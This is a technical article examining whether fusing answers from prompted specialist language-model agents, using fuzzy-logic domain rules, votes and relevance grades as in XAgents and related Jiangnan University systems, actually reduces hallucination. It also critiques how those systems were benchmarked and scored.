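# Rule-weighted fusion of specialist language-model agents as a defence against hallucination

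## Specialist agents, hallucination and the argument for combining answers

Rule-weighted fusion uses several language-model agents to answer a question instead of one. Each agent answers as an expert in a different field, such as history or medicine. Another agent then merges the answers, taking into account how many experts agree and how relevant each expert's field is to the question. Designers of such systems, including Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *XAgents*, argue that merging suppresses hallucination, the presentation of false statements as fact. However, merging may only average errors instead of removing them, and it is hard to tell from the outside which has happened.

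### Models, agents and specialists

Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text, and the model produces text in reply to an instruction, or prompt. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an "AI agent" as a system that uses tools, interacts with its environment and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Work on combining answers uses the word more loosely. An agent there is often just one call to a model with its own instruction, and all the agents often use the same underlying model, called the base model. For example, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested a panel of three medical specialist agents and a moderator that all used the same model.

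A specialist agent is designed to answer from a single field. The simplest way to make one is with an expert prompt, such as "You are a historian; answer as one", which supplies no new knowledge. Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on material from the field. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026) observe in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* that small models tuned this way can reach expert level on specific tasks and still struggle outside them. Another option is to leave the model as it is and give the agent its own documents or tools. With retrieval, software looks up passages in a chosen collection and the model composes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval for medicine because the agent can then decline to answer when the collection holds no evidence.

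These ways of making a specialist can correct different errors. If the base model has not learned a fact, prompting it as a historian or as a physicist will fail, but an agent given a document containing the fact may succeed. Good results from fine-tuned or document-fed specialists are therefore weak evidence of how well a panel of one model under several expert prompts will perform.

A domain rule has the form "IF the question belongs to field k, THEN ask specialist k". Because a question can belong to a field to varying degrees, the system also estimates a relevance grade, such as High, Medium or Low. The source papers call this grade domain membership. The fusing agent receives the specialists' answers and writes or chooses the final answer.

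### Slips and misconceptions

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Jang and colleagues count both kinds when they score medical explanations. They include claims that a reference can refute, such as metformin being the first-line therapy for type 1 diabetes, and claims that no reference can confirm or refute, such as an invented percentage for how often a finding occurs.

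The phrase "presents as fact" matters just as much, because a model that outputs "I don't know" has failed to answer but has not hallucinated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 researchers, each the first author of a paper on hallucination. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish the two, and four reported having done so in their own work.

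Language models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As an example of guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

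An error of this sort, which changes from one attempt to the next, is a slip. A misconception is an error that the model repeats. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew the distinction with a medical example: asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They set such cases apart from consistent errors, which a model may learn from common misconceptions in its training data. (Readers of this literature should watch the word "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use it for slips, and Kim and colleagues use it for errors that survive every rewording of the question.)

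In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined the line between slips and misconceptions exactly. They took a model's most probable answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and classed a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Under this strict threshold, an error that appears in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent but would still win any vote among them, so the boundary between slips and misconceptions is gradual in practice.

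The distinction matters to every method that compares answers, because comparison can only register differences. Semantic entropy, the technique that Farquhar and colleagues developed, shows this in its formula. The method samples, say, ten answers, groups them by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. A high H is a warning that the model may be guessing. Ten answers with one meaning give H = 0, and they do so whether that meaning is true or false. Tan and colleagues measured the consequence with a score on which 1 means perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones and 0.5 is what coin-tossing achieves. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the errors were slips and 0.46 when they were misconceptions. Nor do larger models make the difficulty go away. Across nine models of two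 families, slips became much rarer with size, while misconceptions held steady or grew slightly more common.

Errors are also easier to detect than to correct. A vote can return the right answer only if the model gave it at least once. The model did so for the sotorasib question, but all three of its birthdays were wrong, so a vote among them would be wrong too. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model under many paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings, and counted an error as recoverable if any of these produced the right answer. For two fairly small models, 62% of wrong answers were recoverable, 36% persisted, and the remaining 2% involved some expression of uncertainty. The 36% is an upper limit, since another paraphrase might have produced the right answer. Seven correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty repaired about 30% of the recoverable errors they had flagged,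 and about 4% of the persistent ones.

### Selection, synthesis and repeated sampling

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of combining models by when the combining happens. A system can send the question to one suitable model before any text is generated, merge the models' outputs during generation, or wait for complete answers. Rule-weighted fusion waits for complete answers, which it can then use in two quite different ways.

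Take the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" and three invented answers:

- The history specialist: "In 1869."
- The engineering specialist: "In 1869, after ten years of digging."
- The finance specialist: "In 1859. A company that Ferdinand de Lesseps founded ran it."

The canal opened in 1869. Digging began in 1859, which makes the finance specialist's mistake an easy one.

Selection means picking one existing answer. A vote on the date leaves the history and engineering answers as candidates, and the fusing agent might return the engineering answer in full. This removes the true remark about de Lesseps along with the false date.

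Synthesis combines several answers into a new one. At best, the new answer would include 1869, the ten years of digging and the company, which is better than anything a single specialist supplied. But synthesis can also introduce errors that none of the specialists made, which selection cannot do. A fusing agent that tries to reconcile all three answers might write that the canal opened "in the mid-1860s". Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* that, when long answers are synthesised, a detail mentioned by only one source may be decisive and a claim repeated by several may be wrong.

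In repeated sampling, the system asks the same model the same question several times, without assigning specialist roles, and combines the results, usually by taking the most common answer. Three attempts might well return 1869, 1869 and 1859, which would give the same vote as the three experts did. This makes repeated sampling a hard baseline for any panel to beat.

If the engineering and finance specialists had both answered 1859, they would have made a shared error, which is a mistake that several agents make on the same question, often with the same wrong answer. The false date would then have won the vote, and only the relevance grades could have changed the result to the historian's answer.

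### What a fused answer has to beat

The obvious baseline is a single answer from the same base model. Comparing against it shows whether the full system improves on the model alone, but the comparison favours the system, which uses far more computation. Wu and colleagues' workflow needs five calls per question: three to produce candidate answers, one to analyse them and one to write the result. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, warn that extra computation often confounds the reported gains of multi-agent systems.

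Repeated sampling with equal compute removes that advantage, but researchers have to choose how to measure compute. Tran and Kiela fix the number of thinking tokens, the word fragments that a model generates as intermediate reasoning, and exclude prompts and final answers. A single agent can use the whole token budget, while a team must divide it. This measure still somewhat favours a panel, because it doesn't count the specialists' answers that a fusing agent has to read in its prompt.

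Where the agents run on different base models, the fused answer should also beat the best member, the agent or model that scores highest alone. In Wu and colleagues' results on 100 research questions, the fused answers scored 70.98 out of 100, about five points above the average of the three member models. They scored only 0.47 points above the best member, Claude Opus 5 (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61), so someone who already knew which model was best would have gained little or nothing from the other two.

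The at-least-one-correct score is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. It is the highest accuracy a fusing agent can reach by selecting among the members' answers. If the best member is right on 70% of questions and at least one member is right on 90%, selection can improve on the best member by up to 20 percentage points.

A fair comparison between a panel and a single model must give both the same permission to admit uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the models to do so, the persistent confident errors fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A panel whose prompts allow "I don't know" could therefore hallucinate less than a single model whose prompt does not, even if fusion contributed nothing.

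### The argument in four premises

Written out step by step, the designers' case runs as follows.

1. Specialist agents answer better in their fields than the plain base model does.
2. Their errors differ, so false answers rarely agree.
3. Relevance grades show which answers deserve more trust.
4. The fusing agent uses votes and grades to keep the right answer.

Conclusion: the fused answer contains fewer hallucinations than a single-model answer of equal cost.

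Jang and colleagues trace the second premise through much of the research on combining models, from debates between agents to medical panels: errors are idiosyncratic, and agreement filters them out. A little arithmetic shows how the filter works. Suppose that each of three specialists is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that every question has four equally tempting wrong answers. At least two specialists are right on 89.6% of questions, and there the vote settles the matter. On 2.9% at least two of them agree on the same falsehood, and the vote goes wrong. On another 7.2% the three answers all differ and one of them is right. Votes cannot decide these cases, so this is where the relevance grades have their work to do. (On the last 0.3% all three are wrong in different ways.)

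The table compares this panel with repeated sampling from a base model that is also right 80% of the time. It assumes that the grades identify the right answer in every three-way split, that repeated sampling breaks ties at random, and that grading and fusing take one call each.

| Method | Calls | Right, if all errors are independent slips | Right, if all errors are misconceptions common to every call |
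|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Three plain samples and a vote | 3 | 92% | 80% |
| Three specialists, a vote and faultless grades | 5 | 96.8% | 80% |
| Five plain samples and a vote | 5 | 97.6% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the argument has to establish. The panel is much more accurate than a single answer as long as the errors are slips. It is slightly less accurate than five plain samples, even with perfect grading, because it uses two of its five calls for grading and fusing. To do better with the same number of calls, the panel needs specialists that are more accurate than the plain model, as assumed in the first premise, or whose errors overlap less than those of repeated attempts by one model. If the base model has a misconception that none of the expert prompts corrects, all the specialists give the same wrong answer, and there is no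 other answer for voting or grading to select.

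## How domain rules, relevance grades and the fusing agent work

Domain rules and relevance grades come from fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with vague categories that grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on fuzzy sets. Engineers have used it to control subway trains and washing machines, and researchers now combine it with language models. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand, 2026) reviewed 70 such studies, 40 of which used IF-THEN rules. Hailong Yang, Zhaohong Deng and colleagues at Jiangnan University in China developed three systems of this type between 2024 and 2026: the Generative Fuzzy System, XAgents and the Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System. They differ mainly in how they combine several outputs into one.

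### Weighted rules in a fuzzy system

In ordinary logic a room is either warm or not warm, while in fuzzy logic it belongs to the category "warm" to a degree between 0 and 1. At 26 °C a room might be warm to degree 0.6 and hot to degree 0.2. These degrees describe how well each word fits a known temperature. They are not probabilities, so they need not add up to 1. Relevance grades work the same way. A grade of High for history means that the question is strongly historical, not that the historian's answer is likely to be true.

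An IF-THEN rule attaches an output to a category. In the version that matters here, which Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno proposed in 1985, the THEN part is a formula that gives a number. IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model* describes the whole as a weighted combination of simple submodels, each valid in its own region. For K rules the output is

y = Σ fₖ yₖ / Σ fₖ,

where yₖ is the output of rule k and fₖ is the rule's strength, the degree to which the input fits its IF part. If the IF part has several conditions, the strength is the product of their degrees, as Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, set out. A room that is warm to degree 0.6 and humid to degree 0.5 fits "warm and humid" to degree 0.3. A domain rule has only one condition, the field of the question, so its strength is simply the relevance grade.

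Take two invented rules for a fan, where x is the temperature and the speed is a percentage of the maximum:

- IF the room is warm, THEN speed = 2x − 12.
- IF the room is hot, THEN speed = 4x − 24.

At 26 °C, the two rules give 40% and 80%, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2. The output is their weighted average, (0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.8 = 50%.

Suppose someone has set up the second rule wrongly, so that it returns 0 instead of 80. The output drops by only 20 points, to 30%, because the rule holds a quarter of the total strength. Averaging makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. That may be good enough for a fan, but it usually isn't for facts. An equal-weight average of the three Suez Canal dates from earlier (1869, 1869 and 1859) is about 1866, which is wrong and which no specialist proposed. Other answers, such as film titles, cannot be averaged at all.

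Wu and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a Takagi-Sugeno system computes exactly the same function as a mixture of experts. That is a machine-learning design from 1991 in which a "gate" decides how much weight each of several trained models receives. The THEN parts are the experts and the IF parts are the gate. It is easy to see a panel of language-model specialists in the same way, but the comparison leaves out how the experts become experts. Training a mixture of experts minimises

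E = Σₙ Σₖ wₖ(xₙ) (yₙ − yₖ(xₙ))²,

where xₙ is a training example, yₙ is its correct output and wₖ is expert k's share of the total weight. Where an expert's share is 0.9, its mistakes add a lot to E; where its share is 0.05, they hardly matter. Each expert therefore learns to be accurate on the inputs for which the gate will rely on it. Expert prompts involve no such step. Nothing adjusts the historian so that it does better on questions with a High grade for history.

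### Generative models in the THEN part

A formula like 2x − 12 cannot produce text, so *Generative Fuzzy System for Sequence Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives each rule its own generative model instead.

Yang and colleagues also had to change the IF part, since text does not come with a numeric value, such as a temperature, to test. For each rule, the system picks a "delegate", a typical input that represents the category, for instance by clustering the training data. The strength of the rule is the similarity between the new input and the delegate. In a translation example, three rules covered long, middle-length and short English sentences, with delegates of length 25, 12 and 6. A sentence of length 16 was most similar to the middle delegate, and the final French translation matched the output of the middle rule.

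When the outputs line up item by item, the Generative Fuzzy System takes their weighted sum, as Takagi and Sugeno did. Otherwise, it returns only the output of the strongest rule.

The translation models' outputs line up because, at each position in the sentence, every model scores every word of a shared vocabulary. The system averages these scores before picking each word. Complete answers can't be averaged this way because the fourth word of one specialist's answer has no particular relation to the fourth word of another's.

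This means a panel that works with complete answers can only return the strongest rule's output. The specialist in the most relevant field would decide alone, whether or not the others agreed. XAgents makes agreement count by adding a vote, which comes before rule strength.

### From a task to a fused answer in XAgents

The Generative Fuzzy System trains its models for the task. In XAgents, the specialists are prompts. By default every agent runs on GPT-4, and the model also judges relevance, in words and without a formula. The Jiangnan group published a first design under the name XAgents in 2024 and a new one in 2025. The newer design, as Yang and colleagues describe it, works as follows:

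1. A planner splits the task into subtasks and arranges them in a graph that shows which results feed into which. It also writes down a global goal for the whole task.
2. For each subtask, a domain analyst chooses relevant fields and writes the domain rules, including the prompt for each specialist. The researchers gave it 20 fields to work with.
3. Each rule receives one of six relevance grades: High, Sub-High, Medium, Mid-Low, Lower or Low. (Confusingly, Lower ranks above Low.)
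4. The specialists answer the subtask, taking the results of earlier subtasks into account.
5. The fusing agent merges their answers.
6. A further agent applies the global rule, which grades the merged answer on how well it fits the global goal. If the grade is below Mid-Low, the agent describes what is missing, and the subtask goes back to the domain analyst with this description attached.
7. If a subtask still fails after several rounds, the planner changes the graph. It can drop an irrelevant subtask or split a hard one into simpler ones.
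8. Once all the subtasks have results, the fusing agent merges them into the final output.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an email from the editor of a film magazine. The planner set the global goal of discussing Katharine Hepburn's experience and skill as an actress, and created four subtasks. One was the question "For which movie did Katharine Hepburn win her second Oscar?" The domain analyst chose entertainment and media (High), history (Medium) and biology (Mid-Low). The merged answer was graded only Low for its fit with the global goal, so the question went back under the global rule. It passed after three more rounds. By then, arts and design, graded Medium, had replaced biology. Another subtask, on how one of Hepburn's characters develops psychologically, failed outright. The planner split it into three: who the character is, how she changes, and how a critic would judge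 the change.

The global rule can improve an answer that misses the point, but it compares the answer with a goal that the planner wrote, not with a record of the facts. A false sentence about which film won Hepburn her second Oscar fits a discussion of her career as well as the true one, so catching it is up to the fusing agent. If that agent fails, the error can spread, because later subtasks take earlier results as input.

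The loop also adds model calls. If each agent needs a single call, one round with three specialists takes six calls, one each for the analyst, the three specialists, the fusing agent and the agent that applies the global rule. The Oscar question went through four rounds, which makes 24 calls before counting the planner. Repeated sampling could have used that many calls to get 24 answers to the question from GPT-4.

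### More votes first, higher grade second

When the specialists' answers conflict, the fusing agent follows a rule with two layers. It keeps the claim with more votes, and then the claim from the specialist with the higher relevance grade. After the last round, the three specialists gave these answers to the Oscar question:

- Entertainment and media (High): *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1967)
- History (Medium): *The Lion in Winter* (1968)
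- Arts and design (Medium): *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1967)

*Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*, which won Hepburn her second Oscar, is correct. The history specialist named *The Lion in Winter*, which won her a third a year later. The vote is two to one for the correct film, and the fused answer names only that film, so here fusion removed the error instead of mixing it into the answer.

The grades did not change this result, because a plain majority vote also gives *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*. The grades favour the same answer, with a High and a Medium against a single Medium.

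Yang and colleagues are less clear about what XAgents does when votes and grades conflict. In their general description, they list votes first and grades second. In their explanation of the Hepburn example, more votes and a higher grade each raise confidence in a claim, and the fusing agent excludes claims with low confidence. Neither passage specifies how many votes a High grade is worth. The fusing agent receives its instructions as a prompt, so a language model has to weigh votes against grades, and it may weigh them differently from one question to the next.

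The table compares four ways of settling a conflict. Only the first case in it is real. The weighted vote, the closest equivalent of the Takagi-Sugeno formula for complete answers, uses assumed weights of 0.9 for High, 0.5 for Medium and 0.1 for Low.

| Case | Plain majority | Votes first, then grades | Strongest rule only | Votes weighted by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepburn: High and Medium against Medium | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1.4 to 0.5) |
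| One High against two Low | The two Low specialists' answer | The two Low specialists' answer | The High specialist's answer | The High specialist's answer (0.9 to 0.2) |
| Three different answers, graded High, Medium and Medium | Tie | The High specialist's answer | The High specialist's answer | The High specialist's answer |

If the fusing agent strictly puts votes first, the result differs from a plain majority only when there is a tie. Even a specialist with a Low grade has a full vote. In the first round of the Oscar question, the biology specialist's vote on a film award counted as much as the entertainment and media specialist's. This is very different from a fuzzy system, where a rule with a strength of 0.1 can hardly move the output when other rules are much stronger.

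The grades then matter only when votes tie. With two specialists, every disagreement is a tie, so the grades decide all of them. With three, the grades matter only if all three answers differ, as they did on 7.5% of questions in the earlier calculation. Such three-way splits would be rarer if one wrong answer were more likely than the others, because specialists who erred would agree more often. With five specialists, two answers can also tie at two votes each while the fifth specialist gives a third answer.

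### Grades as words

*Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to questions that come with images, tables or other data. The system extracts information from each type of data, checks for contradictions, and repeats the extraction until it finds none. It then gives the result to all the specialists as shared background.

Each specialist then works through a chain of smaller questions, called hops. After every answer, a "hop rule" grades whether that question was the last one needed. The chain ends only if the grade is High. Otherwise, the model writes the next question and the specialist continues.

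This system also uses six relevance grades, but with different names: High, Upper-Medium, Medium, Lower-Medium, Low and Very-Low. After each hop, it puts the grade in front of the specialist's answer as text:

yₖ ← Concat(μₖ, yₖ),

where yₖ is the answer of specialist k, μₖ is the grade and Concat joins the two. An answer such as "receptor M5" might become "Upper-Medium: receptor M5", and the specialist sees this labelled version when it answers its next question.

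Yang and colleagues call this step weighting, but it works quite differently from weighting in a fuzzy system, where a strength of 0.1 shrinks a rule's contribution to the sum to a tenth of its output. Here, putting the word "Low" in front of a sentence leaves the whole sentence in the prompt. The word's effect depends on how the model responds to it, which no equation specifies.

The final fusion starts with a vote:

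ŷ = arg max over y of Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = y).

The term 1(yᵢ = y) equals 1 if specialist i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for y. The result ŷ is the set of answers with the most votes. It usually has one member, but it has more if there is a tie. Relevance grades enter in the next step:

y_f = arg max over y in ŷ of (max μᵢ over all i with yᵢ = y).

Each answer still in ŷ receives the highest grade among the specialists that gave it, and the answer with the best grade becomes the final answer y_f. Suppose four specialists split two against two. One answer has supporters graded High and Very-Low, and the other has two graded Upper-Medium. The first answer wins because only each answer's best supporter counts.

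The second equation considers only the answers in ŷ. If a single answer has the most votes, it is the only one in ŷ, and the equation returns it whatever the grades are. Two Very-Low specialists who agree will therefore beat one High specialist. Yang and colleagues describe the step as filtering out answers with low domain relevance, but the equations can do this only among tied answers. They confirm this when they explain that the system outputs a sole front-runner directly and compares grades when candidates tie for the most votes.

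If candidates are still tied after the grades, a language model fuses them into a new answer. This may not be rare once the vote is tied. In the XAgents experiments, the grades of the domain rules consistently fell in the top three of the six levels, although the biology rule in the Hepburn example was an exception. If three specialists all disagree, and their grades are spread evenly and independently over three levels, at least two of them tie for the highest grade 44% of the time. With all six levels, the figure would be 24%. After such a tie, the model has to reconcile contradictory answers without votes or grades to guide it.

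### When two answers count as the same

In the worked example for the Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System, the question concerns the protein that the drug haloperidol acts on. The data include a description of the drug, its chemical structure, the protein's sequence, and a graph of known relations between drugs and proteins. The domain analysis identified biology, pharmacology and medicine as the relevant fields. The three specialists gave these answers:

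- Specialist 1 (Upper-Medium): "receptor M5"
- Specialist 2 (High): "Muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M5"
- Specialist 3 (Upper-Medium): "Muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M5"

Yang and colleagues count two votes for the full name and one for "receptor M5". They then note that specialist 2 has the highest grade and return its answer. But "receptor M5" is a short name for the same protein, so the correct count is three to none. The grades again made no difference, because the full name had already won the vote and both specialists who gave it had used the same words.

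No specialist disagreed, so the example cannot show the system rejecting a hallucination. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the specialists may have just repeated the input. All three had the same background information, and the graph in the input already listed the M5 receptor as a target of haloperidol. While checking the data for contradictions, the system had also flagged that haloperidol acts mainly on a different receptor, D2, in clinical use.

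The miscount did no harm here, but it easily could. Imagine five specialists who answer as follows:

- "M5 receptor"
- "receptor M5"
- "muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M5"
- "muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M3"
- "muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M3"

If M5 is correct, three of the five are right. But a program that compares the exact words counts those three as different answers with one vote each, so M3 wins with two. The relevance grades cannot correct this, because M3 alone has the most votes and the system therefore never consults them.

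Matching words more loosely would not solve this. The full name of M5 differs from the full name of M3 by one character but shares only two words with "receptor M5". A program that groups answers by similar spelling would put the two full names together and leave out the short ones. The two sotorasib answers, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, also differ by one character.

The vote therefore needs a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which also groups answers by meaning, uses a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other. The judge must see the question as well, because "receptor M5" on its own does not identify the protein. In the voting equation, yᵢ = y stands for this judgement. Yang and colleagues describe their vote as semantic, counting overlapping outputs, but they give no criterion for when two outputs match, and they count two names for one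 receptor separately. The comparison must also ignore the grade at the front of each answer. Otherwise specialists 2 and 3, which gave the same name under different grades, would count as disagreeing.

Longer answers make the count harder still, because they contain several claims. In the Hepburn example, each answer named a film, a year and an award, and the fusing agent had to work out that the answers conflicted on the film. Voting on whole answers would not work for paragraphs, since no two specialists write the same paragraph. The fusing agent has to count support for each claim separately, and many claims will have only one supporter and no opponent. The two-layer rule in XAgents applies to conflicts, so it does not determine whether to keep such a claim, which could be true, like the finance specialist's remark about de Lesseps, or false, like an invented statistic.

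## What the tests of rule-based systems measured

Yang and colleagues tested XAgents on trivia, word games and logic puzzles, using GPT-4 for every agent. It scored higher than plain GPT-4 and six other methods on all of them. This is good evidence that the whole system finds more right answers than a single attempt, but much weaker evidence that the relevance grades help or that the fused answers contain fewer false statements, because the tests measured neither.

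### The tasks and the scores

All three tasks come from *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023):

- **Trivia Creative Writing.** The model writes a short story that works in the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions. One story about Harry Potter had to include the British prime minister after Arthur Balfour and the illness that killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. There are 100 tasks of each length.
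- **Codenames Collaborative.** The model gives a one-word hint for a few target words in a longer list. The same model then sees only the hint and the list, and guesses the targets. The score is the share of targets it finds, over 50 tasks.
- **Logic Grid Puzzle.** The model reads clues about the residents of two to five houses and works out which house someone lives in. There are 200 puzzles.

Two of the rival methods use a single agent. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a plan or its reasoning before answering, and in Self-Refine it criticises and revises its own answer. The others are multi-agent systems or imitate one. *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that drafts a team of experts and a plan for each task. TDAG splits a problem into subtasks and generates agents for them, while *AgentNet* (2025) describes agents that coordinate without a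 central controller. The table gives the scores in per cent and the number of tokens each method used per Codenames task.

| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 | 515 |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 | 819 |
| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 60.0 | 1,263 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 | 6,272 |
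| TDAG | 78.4 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 67.0 | 6,900 |
| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 7,836 |
| AgentNet | 82.1 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 72.1 | 8,451 |
| XAgents | 84.4 | 88.1 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 6,010 |

XAgents gained most on the logic puzzles, scoring 17.3 points above plain GPT-4, although the puzzles require little knowledge of any field. Chain-of-thought prompting alone achieved 8.1 of those points. XAgents' lead was smallest on Codenames, the task that mixes knowledge and logic, both over plain GPT-4 (8.1 points) and over AgentNet (1.2 points). This result, from Yang and colleagues' own table, contradicts their claim that XAgents gains more on tasks that mix the two than on tasks that need only one.

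### Gains without votes or grades

Wang and colleagues built the tasks to test Solo Performance Prompting, a single prompt that tells the model to name useful participants, such as a film expert, and write out a discussion among them. An "AI Assistant" drafts the answer and revises it until the other participants are satisfied. The method has no separate agents, votes or relevance grades, but it still achieved 54% of XAgents' gain over plain GPT-4 on the five-question trivia task and 69% on the ten-question one.

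Wang and colleagues found no improvement with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if it were the user's turn to reply.

GPT-4 did not benefit either when a task contained only one trivia question. This is evidence against the idea that an expert role draws out knowledge the plain model fails to use, since one question should be enough to show such an effect. The gain on longer tasks may come from answering each question separately before writing the story, which does not require experts. A useful baseline would therefore be plain GPT-4 answering the questions one at a time and then writing the story from its answers.

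Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the specific participants with a generic "Expert". The five-question trivia score fell from 79.9 to 72.9, and they concluded that specific roles work better. But both figures are averages over two settings, with and without an opening message describing GPT-4 as an AI assistant that helps people find information. With the message, the generic version stopped before answering on 18 of 100 tasks. Without it, the generic version never stopped early and scored 79.6, against 79.8 for the specific roles. On the ten-question trivia, the specific roles still led by about three points without the message (84.2 to 81.3).

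### Right answers mentioned, false statements ignored

The trivia score comes from a simple text search. For each question, a program checks whether the story contains the correct answer or one of its listed variants:

score = correct answers mentioned / questions asked.

The score, which XAgents also uses, counts only the correct answers in a story, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to detect factual hallucination. A story that omits an answer loses the same point as one that gives a false answer, so the 15.6% that XAgents missed on the five-question trivia could be any mixture of omissions and hallucinations. False statements elsewhere in the story don't lower the score.

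The score also doesn't distinguish a story that leaves out an error from one that includes it alongside the correct answer. Suppose the specialists disagree about when the Suez Canal opened, and the fusing agent writes that "some date the opening to 1859 and others to 1869". The story contains "1869", so it earns full marks. A fusing agent that mentioned every specialist's answer would reach the at-least-one-correct score, the most that perfect selection could achieve, without rejecting any answer. Nobody has counted how often XAgents' stories include rival answers in this way. It may be rare, since a coherent story has little room for them, but the published scores cannot rule it out.

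A better test would give one point for a right answer, nothing for an omission and a penalty for a false claim, and would also check the rest of the text. The other two tasks do not measure false claims either, because neither involves stating facts about the world. A bad guess in Codenames or a wrong house number is an error of association or reasoning.

The trivia score measures accuracy on unusually hard questions. Wang and colleagues ran a small open-source model on TriviaQA, a large quiz dataset, and kept questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score of about 75% therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary trivia.

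### Scores from different experiments

Most of the single-agent scores in the XAgents comparison appear to come from Wang and colleagues' paper. The figures for plain GPT-4, chain-of-thought and Solo Performance Prompting match theirs to the decimal on all four sets of tasks. AutoAgents' two trivia scores also match those that Chen and colleagues published. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce so many figures exactly, because scores vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran plain GPT-4 three times on the five-question trivia, it scored 75.6, 74.4 and 73.1.

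Reusing published scores is common, but it means the systems did not run under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues accessed GPT-4 through a March 2023 version of the interface, and Chen and colleagues used the June 2023 model. Yang and colleagues write only "GPT-4" in their main text. If they used a later version, some of XAgents' lead could come from the newer model.

Small details of the set-up also affect scores. Solo Performance Prompting's Codenames score of 79.0 is the average of 82.5 with the opening message and 75.5 without it. The score with the message was one point below XAgents' 83.5.

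Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. The five-question trivia test has 500 questions in total, so XAgents' lead of 2.3 points over AgentNet amounts to about 12 questions. Assuming the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. XAgents' lead over plain GPT-4 is 9.8 points, or about four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

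Yang and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each task, to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. A small p-value means that at least one method differs from another, but it does not identify which. The poor chain-of-thought scores on trivia could therefore produce a significant result even if XAgents and AgentNet were equally good.

The p-values, which depend on how many methods the test compares, are also puzzling. For the five-question trivia, Yang and colleagues report a test statistic of 12.561 and a p-value of 0.005. Under the usual chi-squared approximation, this roughly fits a comparison of four methods, but the table lists eight. With eight, the p-value would be about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the ten-question trivia would also be above the threshold (0.14), the one for the logic puzzles would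 be right at it, and only the one for Codenames would be clearly below it.

The scores reported for the 2025 XAgents design are the same as those in the Jiangnan group's 2024 paper on the first design, although the 2025 design added global rules and a task graph that can change during the work. Either these additions made no difference to any score, or the figures belong to the older design. Either way, the scores are no evidence that the additions help.

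### Taking XAgents apart

Yang and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one part of a system to measure how much that part contributed. Removing the rule mechanism lowered performance by 11% on average, and removing the task graph lowered it by 16%.

The rule mechanism covers almost everything within a subtask: the domain analyst, the specialists, the votes, the relevance grades, the fusing agent and the global rule that sends weak answers back for another try. Any of these could account for the 11%. The extra tries alone might improve the score, because each gives GPT-4 another chance to get the right answer.

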